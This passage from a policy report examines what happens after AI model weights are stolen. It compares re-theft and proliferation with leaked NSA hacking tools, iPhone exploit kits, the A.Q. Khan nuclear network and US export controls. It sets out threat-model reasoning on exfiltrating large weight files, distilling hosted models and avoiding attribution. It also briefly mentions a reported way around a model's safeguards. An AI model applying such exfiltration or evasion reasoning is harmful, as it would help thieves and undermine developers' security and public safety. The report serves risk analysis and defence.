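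### How far the mild outcomes carry over

Nobody appears to have traced a catastrophe to any of these leaks, but they may still have caused harm. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) describes how derivatives of Stable Diffusion 1 became effective tools for making sexual images of people without their consent, after the community trained them on pornography and added interfaces that anyone could use. This harm came from openly released weights, and it is uncertain how much NovelAI's leak added. It built up over many small uses of many derivatives, which makes it difficult to trace to a single file.

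We should expect to have seen no catastrophe so far even if leaks of powerful models are very dangerous. LLaMA could write passable text and simple code, but it made frequent mistakes. It could hardly have caused a disaster, so its leak is almost no evidence about what would happen if a model that could cause one leaked. The sample is also small. Even on the generous assumption that the three main leaks were a fair sample of all future ones, the usual 95 per cent upper limit for the chance of a catastrophe per leak, given none in three cases, is 1 − 0.05^(1/3), or about 63 per cent.

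Models have improved a great deal since then. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, reports that the best models in a 2025 OpenAI test of practical biological knowledge scored within five percentage points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. Anthropic said in February 2026 that it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. Neither the test scores nor Anthropic's statement proves that these models would help anyone build such weapons, but nobody had comparable reasons to worry about LLaMA.

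The speed and permanence of the spread are more likely to hold for other stolen models, because neither depends on how capable the model is. Fewer people could run a larger model, but volunteers may reduce the hardware it needs within a week, as they did with LLaMA.

The known cases all came to light because somebody published the weights, so they are a biased sample. A state that stole a model and kept it quiet would not be among them. The cases are good evidence of what happens after weights are published, but not of how often a thief keeps the weights, sells them, shares them with an ally or loses them to another thief.

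## Could stolen weights be stolen again from the state that took them?

Nobody has publicly documented whether any state holds stolen weights, or what happens to weights that a state steals and keeps to itself. Thefts of hacking tools are publicly documented, and these tools resemble weights in that they are secret files, expensive to make, and usable by anyone who copies them. Several intelligence services have lost such tools, and other states were among those who obtained them.

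### The Shadow Brokers, 2016–2017

In 2015 Kaspersky, a Russian security company, described a group of unusually skilled hackers that it called the Equation Group. Researchers generally believe the group is a unit of the US National Security Agency (NSA). In mid-August 2016 unknown people calling themselves the Shadow Brokers posted some of the group's tools online and invited bids for the rest, with no refunds for losing bidders. The sellers promised to publish everything if the bids reached one million bitcoins, then worth more than $500 million. By October the auction had raised about two bitcoins, or little more than $1,000.

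*The Story of Jian* (Itkin and Cohen, 2021), a report from the security company Check Point, gives the dates of what followed. On 8 January 2017 the Shadow Brokers posted a list of folders showing that they had a series of Windows exploits with names beginning with "Eternal". The Washington Post later reported that the NSA had used one of these, EternalBlue, for more than five years and warned Microsoft after learning it had been stolen. Microsoft called off its February security updates and released a patch on 14 March for the flaw that EternalBlue exploited. On 14 April the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue for free, along with many other tools.

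EternalBlue attacked the part of Windows that shares files and printers across a network. It could take over a computer without the user opening anything, so it was well suited to a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to the next. On 12 May, 59 days after the patch, the WannaCry worm began encrypting files and demanding about $300 in bitcoin to unlock them. Europol, the European Union's police agency, counted more than 200,000 victims in 150 countries. In England, the worm disrupted about a third of hospital trusts.

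NotPetya followed on 27 June. It got into companies through a hijacked update of Ukrainian accounting software. It then spread using two exploits from the same leak, EternalBlue and a related one, and passwords it collected from infected machines. It looked like ransomware, but victims who paid could not get their files back. The US and British governments blamed North Korea for WannaCry and Russia's military for NotPetya. If they are right, two states built weapons from a third state's leaked tools without needing to steal them.

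Estimates of the damage vary widely. Itkin and Cohen mention hundreds of millions of dollars for WannaCry, while Axios' *China-linked group used NSA hacking tools before they leaked* (2019) gives billions for each of the two attacks. Tom Bossert, a former White House homeland security adviser, put NotPetya at $10 billion in an interview with Wired. These are rough guesses, not totals of audited losses. Only part of the NotPetya damage is due to the leak, because the worm also used collected passwords to get into patched computers. But the exploits stayed useful for years. In a 2021 interview with Threatpost, Yaniv Balmas of Check Point said the company still saw attacks stemming from the leak, about four years after Microsoft fixed the flaw.

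It is still unclear how the NSA lost the tools. A hacker might have found them on a server that an NSA operator had used for an attack and forgotten to clean, or an insider might have taken them. Investigators looked closely at Harold Martin, a contractor who had hoarded about 50 terabytes of data, much of it secret, at his home and in his car. A court sentenced him to nine years in prison in 2019, but prosecutors never accused him of supplying the Shadow Brokers.

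### Tools that rival states copied

Chinese hackers had some of the same tools before the Shadow Brokers posted anything. *Buckeye*, a report by the American security company Symantec, describes an attack on a target in Hong Kong on 31 March 2016 by a group that Symantec also calls Buckeye. The group used a variant of DoublePulsar, an Equation Group backdoor (a program that lets intruders return to a computer they have broken into). An hour later, it attacked an educational institution in Belgium. The group's variant appeared to support newer versions of Windows than the one the Shadow Brokers later published, so the group probably had a different source.

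Symantec favors the explanation that Buckeye recorded the network traffic of an Equation Group attack and rebuilt the tools from it. It sees less support for a break-in at a poorly protected Equation Group server or help from an insider. Buckeye never used the program with which the Equation Group managed its tools, which suggests that it had only a few of them, as one would expect if it had only observed an attack. In a statement carried by Scoop's *Buckeye attack group used Equation Group tools pre-Shadow Brokers leak*, Symantec called this the first case it had seen of a group recovering unknown tools used against it and attacking others with them. Symantec expressed more confidence there than in its report, where it treats the route as unknown. CERT-EU (2019), the computer security service of the EU's institutions, also treats the route as unknown.

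Buckeye also improved on what it took by writing its own program to deliver DoublePulsar. The program exploited two flaws, one that the Equation Group had already been exploiting and another that Microsoft did not learn about until Symantec reported it in September 2018. The group's other known activity stopped in mid-2017, and US prosecutors charged three alleged members that November. But someone kept using the delivery program with different malware until at least September 2018. Symantec could not tell whether these were the same people or an associated group that Buckeye had given the tools to.

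In another case, the group that copied an exploit had the actual files. Itkin and Cohen were studying an exploit that Microsoft had attributed to APT31, also a Chinese group, when they found that a table of settings in it matched one in the Shadow Brokers' leak. The exploit, which they call Jian, let an intruder who already had some access to a Windows computer take full control of it. APT31 had copied it by about October 2014 from an Equation Group exploit from 2013 or earlier. The group used its version from at least 2015 until the American defence company Lockheed Martin caught it and told Microsoft, which patched the flaw in March 2017.

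APT31 apparently did not fully understand what it had copied. Jian contains code for Windows 2000, which never had the flaw. The Equation Group had a reason to include this code, because its exploit shared parts with another that did work on Windows 2000. A message added by APT31's programmers also wrongly describes the flaw as an overflow. The exploit worked anyway, just as stolen weights would work for someone who didn't know what the numbers meant. Itkin and Cohen think APT31 could have captured the files when the Equation Group attacked a Chinese target or a third party's network that APT31 was also watching. APT31 could also have broken into the Equation Group's own servers.

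In October 2019 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and the NSA reported a break-in of that last kind, in which Turla, a group linked to Russia, got into the servers of Iranian hackers. Turla obtained lists of their current victims and the code needed to build their tools. It also used their control panels to install its own software on computers that the Iranians had already hacked. This is closer to re-theft than the Chinese cases, because Turla took over access that the Iranians had gained by hacking.

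### Coruna, 2025–2026

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) is the fullest recent account of a hacking tool with several successive users. It describes Coruna, a kit of 23 iPhone exploits. An iPhone has several layers of protection, so an attacker needs a chain of exploits, with one to run code in the web browser and others to escape the browser and take over the phone. The kit had five complete chains, which covered versions of Apple's iOS from September 2019 to December 2023. Loading a web page was enough to infect a vulnerable phone.

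Google's researchers captured parts of the Coruna kit in February 2025, when a customer of a commercial surveillance company was using it against a few targets. That summer they found the same code on many hacked Ukrainian websites, where a suspected Russian espionage group was using it against selected iPhones in a particular area. By the end of the year, a criminal group operating from China had put the kit on a very large number of fake websites, mostly about finance. The sites attacked vulnerable iPhones regardless of location and searched them for cryptocurrency wallets and bank details. Nextgov's *Potential US-built hacking tools obtained by foreign spies and cybercriminals, research says* (2026) reports that iVerify, a phone security company that analysed the kit independently, called this the "first known mass iOS attack" of its kind.

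Google does not know how the kit passed between these groups, but suspects a market in second-hand exploits. Apple's patch dates fit that suspicion. Apple had fixed the newest of the browser flaws in January 2024, more than a year before Google first saw the kit, so all three users were attacking phones without current updates. An intelligence service with newer exploits would have had less use for Coruna by then, and less reason to guard it or refuse to sell it. The users may have got the kit in a different order from the one in which Google noticed them.

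Coruna may have come from an American contractor. Its code contains long comments in native English. Rocky Cole, iVerify's co-founder, said in an interview quoted in Schneier on Security's *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked* (2026) that Coruna cost millions of dollars to develop and resembled other code publicly attributed to the US government. Bug.hr's *Ruski špijuni koristili alate američkog L3Harrisa za hakiranje iPhonea* summarises a TechCrunch report in which two anonymous former employees of L3Harris, a US defence contractor, said that the company's Trenchant division had built at least part of the kit. Trenchant sells only to the US government and its allies in the Five Eyes intelligence partnership. A former Trenchant manager sold eight of its tools to a Russian broker, which could explain how the Russian group got Coruna, but nobody has publicly shown that Coruna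 was among them.

Two of the exploits target flaws that unknown attackers had used in a campaign Kaspersky discovered in 2023. Kaspersky confirmed the overlap to The Hacker News (2026). The overlap is weak evidence of a common author, because the flaws had been public since 2023 and another skilled team could have written its own exploits for them.

### DarkSword and the criminal market

Several groups were using DarkSword, another iPhone exploit chain, within months of its first known appearance. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (2026) describes attacks from November 2025 by an unidentified group with targets in Saudi Arabia, by customers of the Turkish surveillance company PARS Defense, and by the suspected Russian group that had used Coruna. The groups differed widely in how carefully they protected it. In the PARS Defense attacks, parts of the code were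 hard to read and the exploits travelled to the phone encrypted, so someone who only recorded the traffic could not copy them. The suspected Russian group installed spyware that still contained its programmers' comments and full debugging messages.

Criminals now use both kits on a large scale. In *MoldyRoost*, Roshan and Stein (2026) linked more than 480 advertising domains to one operation that attacked iPhone users in over 47 countries between May and November 2026. The operators bought online advertisements and infected the phones of people who tapped on them, if the phones were vulnerable. Antipov (2026) reports in *Шпионское ПО для iPhone больше не для шпионов* that iVerify attributed about 75 per cent of the infections it detected to criminal campaigns using Coruna and DarkSword. The figure covers only iVerify's users, and its consumer service found infections in only about one in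 every 935 scans. But it shows that criminals can come to use spies' tools more often than spies do, in this case less than two years after Google first saw Coruna in a targeted operation.

### Why a model is harder to capture in use

Most exploits have to reach the victim's computer to work, so each attack gives defenders a chance to record them. Google, for example, retrieved the complete Coruna kit from the criminals' own websites. A model's weights can stay on the holder's server. Only the model's answers have to leave it, which might be a deceptive email, a piece of malware or a list of flaws to exploit, and a victim who recorded all of them would still not have the weights.

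A victim of the state's hackers could try distillation, but that requires many of the model's answers, preferably with the questions that produced them. The victim would see only a small part of what the model wrote and might not know that a model had written it. The route that probably gave Buckeye its tools would therefore be of little use against a model in a secure data centre. It would be more useful if the state put the weights in the field, for instance on a server at a foreign base that had to work without a connection to headquarters. Anyone who captured the server might then get the weights too, unless the state had protected them with strong encryption.

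Weights are also much larger than cyber weapons. Itkin and Cohen point out that moving a cyber weapon to another continent can be as simple as sending an email. One of the modules that criminals used with Coruna is about 257 kilobytes, so a 500 GB model is nearly two million times as large. That size makes it harder to transfer the weights unnoticed, as it does when they are stolen from the developer. But an intruder may have months to send the file in pieces, and an insider may take far more than one file. The 50 terabytes that Harold Martin took could have held a hundred copies of such a model.

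No patch can disable stolen weights, which also helps a later thief. Someone who obtained EternalBlue in 2018 could use it only against computers that lacked the 2017 update, but weights stolen again a year after the first theft would work as well as ever.

### More users mean more places to steal from

A state that kept its copy in a single room would give up many of the benefits of having stolen it. Its armed forces, intelligence agencies, weapons laboratories and contractors might all want the model, and each site with its own copy would be another target. If a rival has the same chance *p* of stealing the weights from any one site in a year, and there are *n* sites, then

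chance of at least one re-theft in a year = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With an invented *p* of 2 per cent, the chance of at least one theft is 2 per cent for one site and about 33 per cent for twenty. The formula assumes the sites are independent. If they share the same weaknesses, thefts will tend to happen together, so the chance of at least one will be lower, but a single intrusion could then expose several copies.

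A rival can also try to steal the weights directly from the developer. Suppose its chance of succeeding there in a year is 10 per cent, which is also an invented figure. If the thief holds one copy, which the rival has a 2 per cent chance of stealing in a year, the rival's total chance rises to only 11.8 per cent. Twenty such copies would raise it to about 40 per cent. Re-theft therefore adds little to the risk as long as the developer is the easiest target and the thief keeps its copy in one place. It would matter more if the developer improved its security after the first theft, because a rival would then have more reason to target the thief instead.

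The state can avoid much of this risk by running the model centrally and letting its agencies and contractors send requests. A careless contractor might then lose a password but not the weights. But agencies would have to reveal their secret work to whoever ran the servers, and an outage would affect all of them at once.

### Would the thief guard the copy better than the developer?

A state has some advantages over an AI company in guarding the weights. It has no paying customers, so it can keep the model in a building with no internet connection. It can also give access to far fewer people than a company whose engineers are always changing and testing the model. Adopting the measures that Rosen recommends to AI companies would slow a spy agency's work less than a company's, because the agency already works this way. The state would also want to hide the theft, since if it were discovered,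 the state could face retaliation and other states could learn where to find a copy.

Yet even experienced agencies have guarded their own secrets badly. The NSA lost the Equation Group's tools, and an employee of the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) stole a large part of its hacking tools in 2016. WikiLeaks began publishing the material in March 2017. The CIA's internal review, parts of which Senator Ron Wyden released in 2020, found that staff had shared administrator passwords and that the agency had no effective controls on removable drives. The review could only estimate that between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes had been taken. It concluded that the CIA might still not have known about the loss if a foreign state had taken the data and not published it.

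The agencies had made these tools themselves, and they might guard one stolen AI model more carefully than hundreds of programs their hackers needed every day. But a model that many people use would create the same conflict between security and convenience.

Contractors may be easier to steal from. In February 2024 someone published internal documents of I-Soon, a Chinese company that hacked foreign governments and companies for China's police and intelligence services. The documents included employees' chats and lists of organisations the company claimed to have broken into. The leak shows that a firm that steals for a state can lose its own files, although I-Soon may have guarded those less carefully than the most valuable data it stole. Criminals have been careless even with their main tools. The group in China left a version of Coruna on a website with all of its exploits readable, and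 in November 2026 Roshan and Stein found the source code of the advertising operation on one of its servers.

Neither of the two Chinese espionage groups, Buckeye and APT31, is known to have had its Equation Group tools stolen. Lockheed Martin found Jian because APT31 had used it in an attack. A group running a stolen model on its own servers would not expose the weights in this way. But if another intelligence service had copied the tools from APT31, there would probably be no public sign of it, so the known cases cannot be used to estimate how often stolen tools are stolen again.

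A state's best facility would probably protect the weights better than a developer at or below SL3, but its least careful contractor would probably protect them worse. The risk of a second theft may therefore depend more on how many organisations receive the file than on the state's general level of skill.

The developer might never learn of a second theft. The NSA had a reason to tell Microsoft about EternalBlue, because Microsoft could repair the flaw. A state that lost a stolen model would have no comparable reason to warn the developer, because the developer could not disable the new copy. A warning would also amount to admitting the first theft.

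## Would a state pass stolen weights to its allies or proxies?

A state that guards its copy well against other thieves may still choose to share it. Nobody appears to have publicly documented a state giving stolen weights to an ally or a proxy, so most of the evidence has to come from how states have shared weapons. Nuclear technology has the longest record, and political scientists disagree about why governments shared it.

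### Why states have shared dangerous technology

Kroenig (2009), in *Exporting the Bomb*, studied sensitive nuclear assistance, which means helping a country without nuclear weapons to design a bomb, giving it the material for one, or building it a plant that can make the material. Kroenig argues that when a country gets the bomb, the main losers are states strong enough to send an army there, because they can no longer do so safely. Good Authority's *Why do states share nuclear secrets* sets out the predictions that follow. A state is less likely to help a country the more powerful it is relative to that country, and more likely to help if the two share an enemy. The superpowers, which can fight anywhere, press all other states not to help at all.

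Kroenig tested this on a data set of nuclear transfers and found that the supplier's strategic position mattered most. Money seems to have mattered less, since the deals were not very profitable. France helped Israel from 1959 to 1965, soon after the Suez crisis had shown how little military power France could still project, and China helped Pakistan as a counterweight to India. The theory's main weakness is that it rests on few cases, probably little more than a dozen, so reclassifying two or three could change the result. In three of the cases the supplier was Pakistan, whose government denies having decided to make the transfers.

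Help with peaceful nuclear technology, such as reactors and training, is far more common. Fuhrmann's *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* argues that governments give it to strengthen their allies, to court their enemies' enemies and, if they are democracies, to support other democracies. It tests this on more than 2,000 agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. His *Atomic Assistance* adds that suppliers also hoped for favours such as better access to oil. But his dissertation, *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy*, found that countries receiving civilian help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to get the bomb. Cause and effect are hard to separate, because a government that already wants a bomb has a good reason to ask for a reactor. The agreements also vary widely, from exchanges of visitors to whole power stations.

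Lieber and Press (2013), in *Why States Won't Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, think fear of discovery would stop states from giving terrorists nuclear weapons. The Belfer Center's *States Will Not Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists* reports that investigators traced 73 per cent of past high-casualty terrorist attacks to the groups responsible, and 97 per cent of attacks that killed ten or more people in the United States or on the territory of a major ally. Once the group was known, its state sponsor would be fairly easy to find, because few states sponsor terrorism and Pakistan is the only one of them with nuclear weapons or enough material to make them. The victim would not need proof beyond doubt to respond. In Lieber and Press's example, described in the Wilson Quarterly's *Who's Afraid of Nuclear Terrorism*, lingering doubts would hardly protect Iran from retaliation after a Hezbollah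 nuclear attack on Israel.

However, the percentages come from conventional attacks, and no state is known to have given terrorists a nuclear weapon, so nobody can test the argument directly. The argument also covers only deliberate transfers by a government. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation makes this objection in the title of *New Study Downplays Threat of “Nuclear Handoff,” But Nuclear Terrorism Threat Remains* (2013), and Levi's *Deterring State Sponsorship of Nuclear Terrorism* treats a security breach as a separate danger from an authorised transfer. The threat of retaliation can motivate a government to guard its weapons better, but it may not deter an official who sells them in secret.

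### From a Dutch laboratory to Libya

In 1972 Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, started work for a Dutch subcontractor of URENCO, a British, Dutch and West German company that enriches uranium. Enrichment raises the share of the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction. The same centrifuges, which are fast-spinning cylinders, can enrich uranium slightly for power stations or much further for bombs. His work included translating German centrifuge documents. He left for Pakistan in December 1975 with designs for two types of centrifuge and a list of the companies that supplied the parts. A Dutch court convicted him in his absence in 1983, but the conviction was overturned two years later because he had not been properly served with the summons.

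Pakistan gave Khan his own enrichment laboratory, at Kahuta. The Pakistani versions of the two machines became known as the P-1 and the more advanced P-2. They produced weapon-grade uranium in the 1980s, and the country tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. By then Khan and a network of foreign businessmen were selling to others:

- Iran bought P-1 drawings and sample parts in 1987. In the mid-1990s it received parts for about 500 P-1 machines and drawings of the P-2. It also had a document on shaping uranium metal into hemispheres, a step in making a bomb, which Iran said it had not asked for.
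- Libya received 20 complete P-1 machines and most of the parts for 200 more from 1997. It got two P-2 machines in 2000 and ordered 10,000. The network also supplied uranium in the gaseous form that centrifuges use and, in late 2001 or early 2002, drawings for a warhead.
- North Korea received nearly two dozen machines of both types around the end of the 1990s, according to the memoirs of Pervez Musharraf, then Pakistan's president. Many analysts believe that Pakistan got missile technology in exchange, but Pakistan says it paid for the missiles in cash.

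In October 2003, American and British intelligence had a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya diverted to an Italian port. Libya gave up its nuclear weapons programme that December and handed over warhead drawings, which reportedly arrived in bags from an Islamabad tailor and included pages in Chinese. Officials told reporters that the design matched a bomb China had tested on a missile in 1966, and that China had probably given it to Pakistan in the early 1980s. China has not confirmed this. If the officials were right, a design that China gave one ally to help it against India had spread some twenty years later to Libya, with which China had no such alliance.

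In February 2004 Khan confessed on television and said he had acted without the government's permission. Musharraf pardoned him the next day, and Khan later retracted the confession. It is hard to believe that nobody in the army noticed centrifuges leaving the country, but outsiders have never established who approved what. If the government approved the sales, they support Kroenig's theory of strategic choice. If Khan acted alone, the case suggests that even when a state decides to keep stolen weights secret, one disloyal person able to copy them could still pass them on.

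*Proliferation Rings* (Braun and Chyba, 2004) distinguishes two kinds of nuclear proliferation. In the older kind, first-tier proliferation, a country buys or steals technology from private companies or established state nuclear programmes, as Pakistan did from URENCO. As The Wilson Quarterly's *Coping with the Nuclear Genie* explains, second-tier proliferation is trade between developing countries, so protecting the technology in developed countries is no longer enough. Braun and Chyba called the resulting networks proliferation rings and thought they were far more extensive than people had realised. Later events partly support this view. According to the US government, North Korea helped Syria build a reactor, which Israel bombed in 2007. But of Khan's three known customers, only North Korea has built a bomb, and it had a separate plutonium programme before it got his centrifuges.

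Drawings alone did not give the buyers a bomb. Libya still had no working enrichment plant when it gave up its weapons programme, several years after its first delivery. Someone who receives weights needs only suitable servers and could be using the model within days. The second-tier trade should therefore be much easier with weights, and a customer would depend less on the seller for parts or advice. But Khan left the Netherlands twelve years before the first known sale to Iran. A stolen model would be worthless long before twelve years had passed, so a state that wants something in return for it has to trade quickly.

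Part of Khan's stock also became digital. In 2008 David Albright, a former weapons inspector, reported that investigators had found electronic designs for a smaller warhead on computers belonging to the Tinners, a Swiss family of engineers in the network. Nobody knew how many copies the network's customers had. The Swiss government had already destroyed the family's files in front of international inspectors, but it later found that its own prosecutors still had copies of some of them.

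### Help that a supplier regretted or rationed

In October 1957 the Soviet Union agreed to help China build nuclear weapons and promised it a sample bomb. The case fits Kroenig's argument poorly, because the Soviet Union was a superpower helping a much weaker neighbour. The two governments did share an enemy, the United States, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wanted Chinese support in disputes within the communist world. But they soon quarrelled. In June 1959 the Soviet government told China that it would not send the bomb, and in the summer of 1960 it withdrew well over a thousand experts, most of whom worked in ordinary industry.

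The withdrawal delayed China's bomb but didn't stop it. Chinese engineers finished an enrichment plant that Soviet experts had helped design, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964. Less than five years later, Soviet and Chinese soldiers were fighting on their border. A state that supplied weights and then changed its mind would have even less to withhold, because it would have no experts to call home and the recipient would already have a complete working copy.

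Iran has been more careful with Hezbollah in Lebanon and the Houthis in Yemen. It supplied Hezbollah with rockets for decades. According to Israel, it later sent kits for making unguided rockets precise, and the kits were easier to smuggle than whole missiles. In January 2018 a panel of United Nations experts reported that missiles the Houthis had fired at Saudi Arabia were of Iranian origin and had probably arrived in pieces for assembly in Yemen. Iran denies arming the Houthis. A supplier of parts can slow or stop deliveries and choose which weapons to keep for itself.

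Rationing did not give Iran full control. American officials said in 2015 that the Houthis had taken Yemen's capital, Sanaa, against Iranian advice. When the Houthis attacked merchant ships from November 2023, the United States and Britain bombed Yemen in response, but for more than a year neither struck Iran. Few people doubted that the Houthis' missiles came from Iran, yet Iran did not face the devastating retaliation that Lieber and Press expect after a nuclear attack. Governments would very probably treat leaked weights more like those missiles than like a nuclear bomb, unless someone used the weights to cause a disaster comparable to a nuclear attack.

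### Rules against passing things on

Governments that lawfully sell weapons try to control what happens to them after the sale. A foreign government that buys American weapons must promise not to give them to anyone else without US permission, known as retransfer consent. It must also use them only for agreed purposes and protect them about as well as the United States would. Other exporters have similar rules. In 2022, Switzerland refused to let Germany send Swiss-made ammunition to Ukraine, and Germany complied.

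American officials check on the weapons after delivery, and for sensitive equipment, such as portable anti-aircraft missiles, they compare serial numbers with a list. These checks can fail even when the buyer cooperates. In January 2024 the Pentagon's inspector general reported that, mostly because of the war, inventories were overdue for about $1 billion of the $1.7 billion in closely monitored equipment sent to Ukraine. The report did not find that anyone had diverted the equipment. Checking serial numbers would be useless for weights, because an ally could give away a perfect copy and still show inspectors the original file.

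The United States briefly had a rule of this kind for weights, the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published on 13 January 2025. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* explains that the rule required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and that BIS believed no existing model met this threshold. BIS would normally refuse licences for most countries outside a list of close allies. The rule exempted published weights and any closed model trained with less computing power than the published model that had used the most. A closed model could therefore lose its protection when someone released an open-weight model trained with more computing power, even if the closed model was still better at something dangerous.

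The control still applied after the weights changed hands. It covered re-exports and transfers within a country, and it could apply to models trained abroad on chips under American control, as Simpson Thacher & Bartlett's *BIS Announces Worldwide Export Controls On Advanced Chips And AI Models* (2025) points out. A Chinese company would have needed a US licence to give its own model to another company in China. BIS would probably have struggled to enforce that. In its *AI Diffusion Rule*, BIS acknowledged the difficulty when it warned cloud companies of a substantial risk that customers would send weights abroad "due to their digital nature".

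The rule never took practical effect. Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* reports that on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the government announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. The rule remained formally in place for another eighteen months, and Pillsbury, a law firm, advised exporters to keep checking their transactions against it. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes the replacement, which took effect on 19 November 2026 and formally removed the control on weights without adding a new one.

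The new rule mostly covers chips. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre that rents more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. A data centre that starts doing so later also needs permission, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), so the rule is somewhat like retransfer consent. But the limit corresponds to roughly 760 of Nvidia's H200 chips, and eight can run a trillion-parameter model at 4 bits. The rule could therefore hinder a company that wanted to serve a stolen model to millions of people, but a small team could stay far below the limit. WilmerHale doubts that BIS has the legal authority for the whole rule, because BIS had earlier said that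 its rules didn't cover renting out computing power and had asked Congress for a new law, which has not passed.

A state that steals weights would ignore American export licensing rules and decide for itself whether to pass the weights on. The rules can still stop a developer or a lawful customer from being careless, and they let prosecutors charge a middleman.

### Sharing the model without the file

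A state can avoid most of these problems by hosting the model, so that the ally sends requests to the state's servers and never gets the weights. The state can also read the requests and limit what the ally can ask for. The ally could still try distillation, which means training its own model on the hosted model's answers, but the resulting model would probably be weaker than the original.

In June 2026 the United States showed that a government can quickly shut off access to hosted models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), an export control directive arrived at 5.21 pm on 12 June and barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic shut off both models for every customer to be sure of complying. It understood that the government was worried about a way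 around Fable's safeguards, but considered the flaw too minor to justify the order. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the directive.

The government restored access in steps. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 (Gold, 2026, *US government allows Anthropic limited release of AI model*). There were more than 100 of these partners, according to a source quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic resumes limited Mythos 5 rollout after US eases restrictions*, and Anthropic described them as American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. The controls on both models ended four days later. *Trump puts allies on notice* (Ya Libnan, 2026), a repost of an Axios story, reports that the Commerce Department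 can still withdraw access and that Anthropic had planned to offer Mythos to 150 more organisations in over 15 countries.

Allied governments have been asking for this kind of access. At their June summit, G7 leaders discussed opening American models to "trusted partners", according to sources in The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*. In early July the European Commission was still negotiating for access to Mythos, but it could meanwhile use OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. None of this involved giving an ally the weights. However, these models belonged to American companies that sell access, and a government may treat lawful models it wants to protect differently from models stolen from a foreign rival.

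Chinese companies publish the weights of strong models, so other countries can already get model files from China. According to the Atlantic Council's *The best AI you can own is Chinese*, President Xi Jinping promoted open-source AI as a benefit to the world on 17 July 2026, a day after 29 countries set up an AI cooperation organisation with headquarters in Shanghai. This fits Fuhrmann's account of technology as a way to win friends. The published models also give China less reason to share a stolen American one, since it can offer its partners a legal model that is nearly as good for most purposes and doesn't reveal a theft. This argument is weaker for Russia or North Korea, which have no comparable models to give away.

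### When a state would hand over the file anyway

If the ally uses a hosted model, the host can see from its requests what it is working on, and an intelligence service might not want even a close friend to know which networks it is trying to break into. The Atlantic Council makes a similar point about companies, which have to show a provider their data to get useful answers. The ally also has to trust that the service will continue. After the June shutdown, A.J. Bhadelia, who handles government affairs for Cohere, a Canadian AI company that competes with Anthropic, described the attitude of governments towards American technology as "We'll build around what we can't". An ally with something valuable to trade could insist on getting the weights themselves for either reason.

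A state hosting a stolen model might sometimes have its own reasons to give a partner the weights. If it is short of chips, it might be unable to run the model for others and could offer the file to a partner with better data centres. It might also share the file in a war if it expected to lose its servers or its connections abroad. A partner whose forces have to use the model offline needs a local copy.

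Suppose that giving an ally the file rather than hosted use is worth *G* to the state, that the ally has a chance *q* of losing or passing on the copy, and that this would cost the state *L*. The state gains from the transfer only if

*G* > *q* × *L*

If the loss from a leak, *L*, would be twenty times the value of the transfer, the state should refuse whenever it puts *q* above 5 per cent. Part of *L* is the lost advantage over everyone who doesn't have the model, and this part shrinks as open-weight models catch up. States should therefore be more willing to share the weights as they get older and less dangerous, much as the iPhone exploits in Coruna seem to have changed hands once newer ones existed. The embarrassment of a proven theft, which is also part of *L*, may last longer.

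Another part of *L* is the harm that others could do to the state with the weights it passes on. Kroenig's reasoning applies here with one change. For a model that is good at breaking into computers, how much a country has to lose from such attacks matters more than the reach of its army. China, with its banks, factories and hospitals online, has a lot to lose if the model spreads. North Korea has few connected computers, a record of selling weapons technology and a constant need for money. On this reasoning, it would be the least reluctant to pass weights on, although it is also less capable than China of stealing them from a well-defended developer.

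The state could also limit its help, as Iran does. It could give the ally a smaller model trained by distillation, or a version of the original retrained for a single task, although the ally might be able to train some of the other abilities back in. It could also supply a locked server that keeps the weights encrypted, so the ally could run the model offline but would have no usable copy of the weights unless its engineers could break the encryption. For a proxy such as a hacking group, the state could run the model itself and hand over only the finished malware. Defenders could eventually patch against that malware, and the group would not have the model to make more.

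All this assumes that the state decides whether to share the weights. Khan's career suggests that the people who run a secret programme may sell its technology to customers of their own, and weights are easier to smuggle out than centrifuges because they can be copied as a file.

### Could anyone trace a leaked copy to the state?

If an ally lost the weights and they turned up in public, the developer could compare the file with its own and show that it was the stolen model, even if somebody had rounded its numbers or retrained it. The developer might also recognise the internal version, which would narrow down the date of the theft. But it could not tell from the file who had held the weights in between. A watermark like the one in Miqu would help only if the thief had marked the copies it gave to different allies, and the thief would have little reason to publish what it found.

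Copied weights would be harder to trace to their source than nuclear equipment, because a file carries no physical residue from the building it came from. In 2003, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency found particles of highly enriched uranium on centrifuge parts in Iran, which said it had imported the parts second-hand. Samples from Pakistan later matched most of the particles.

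Investigators would have to rely on other clues, such as intercepted messages, defectors and traces of the original break-in. If the developer had strong security, they would at least have a short list of suspects, because few states could have stolen the weights and fewer would have given them to the particular ally that lost them. A short list is one reason Lieber and Press expect that a nuclear sponsor would be identified. The list would be longer if the developer's security was at or just below SL3, and every state on it could blame an insider or claim that somebody else had stolen the copy first.

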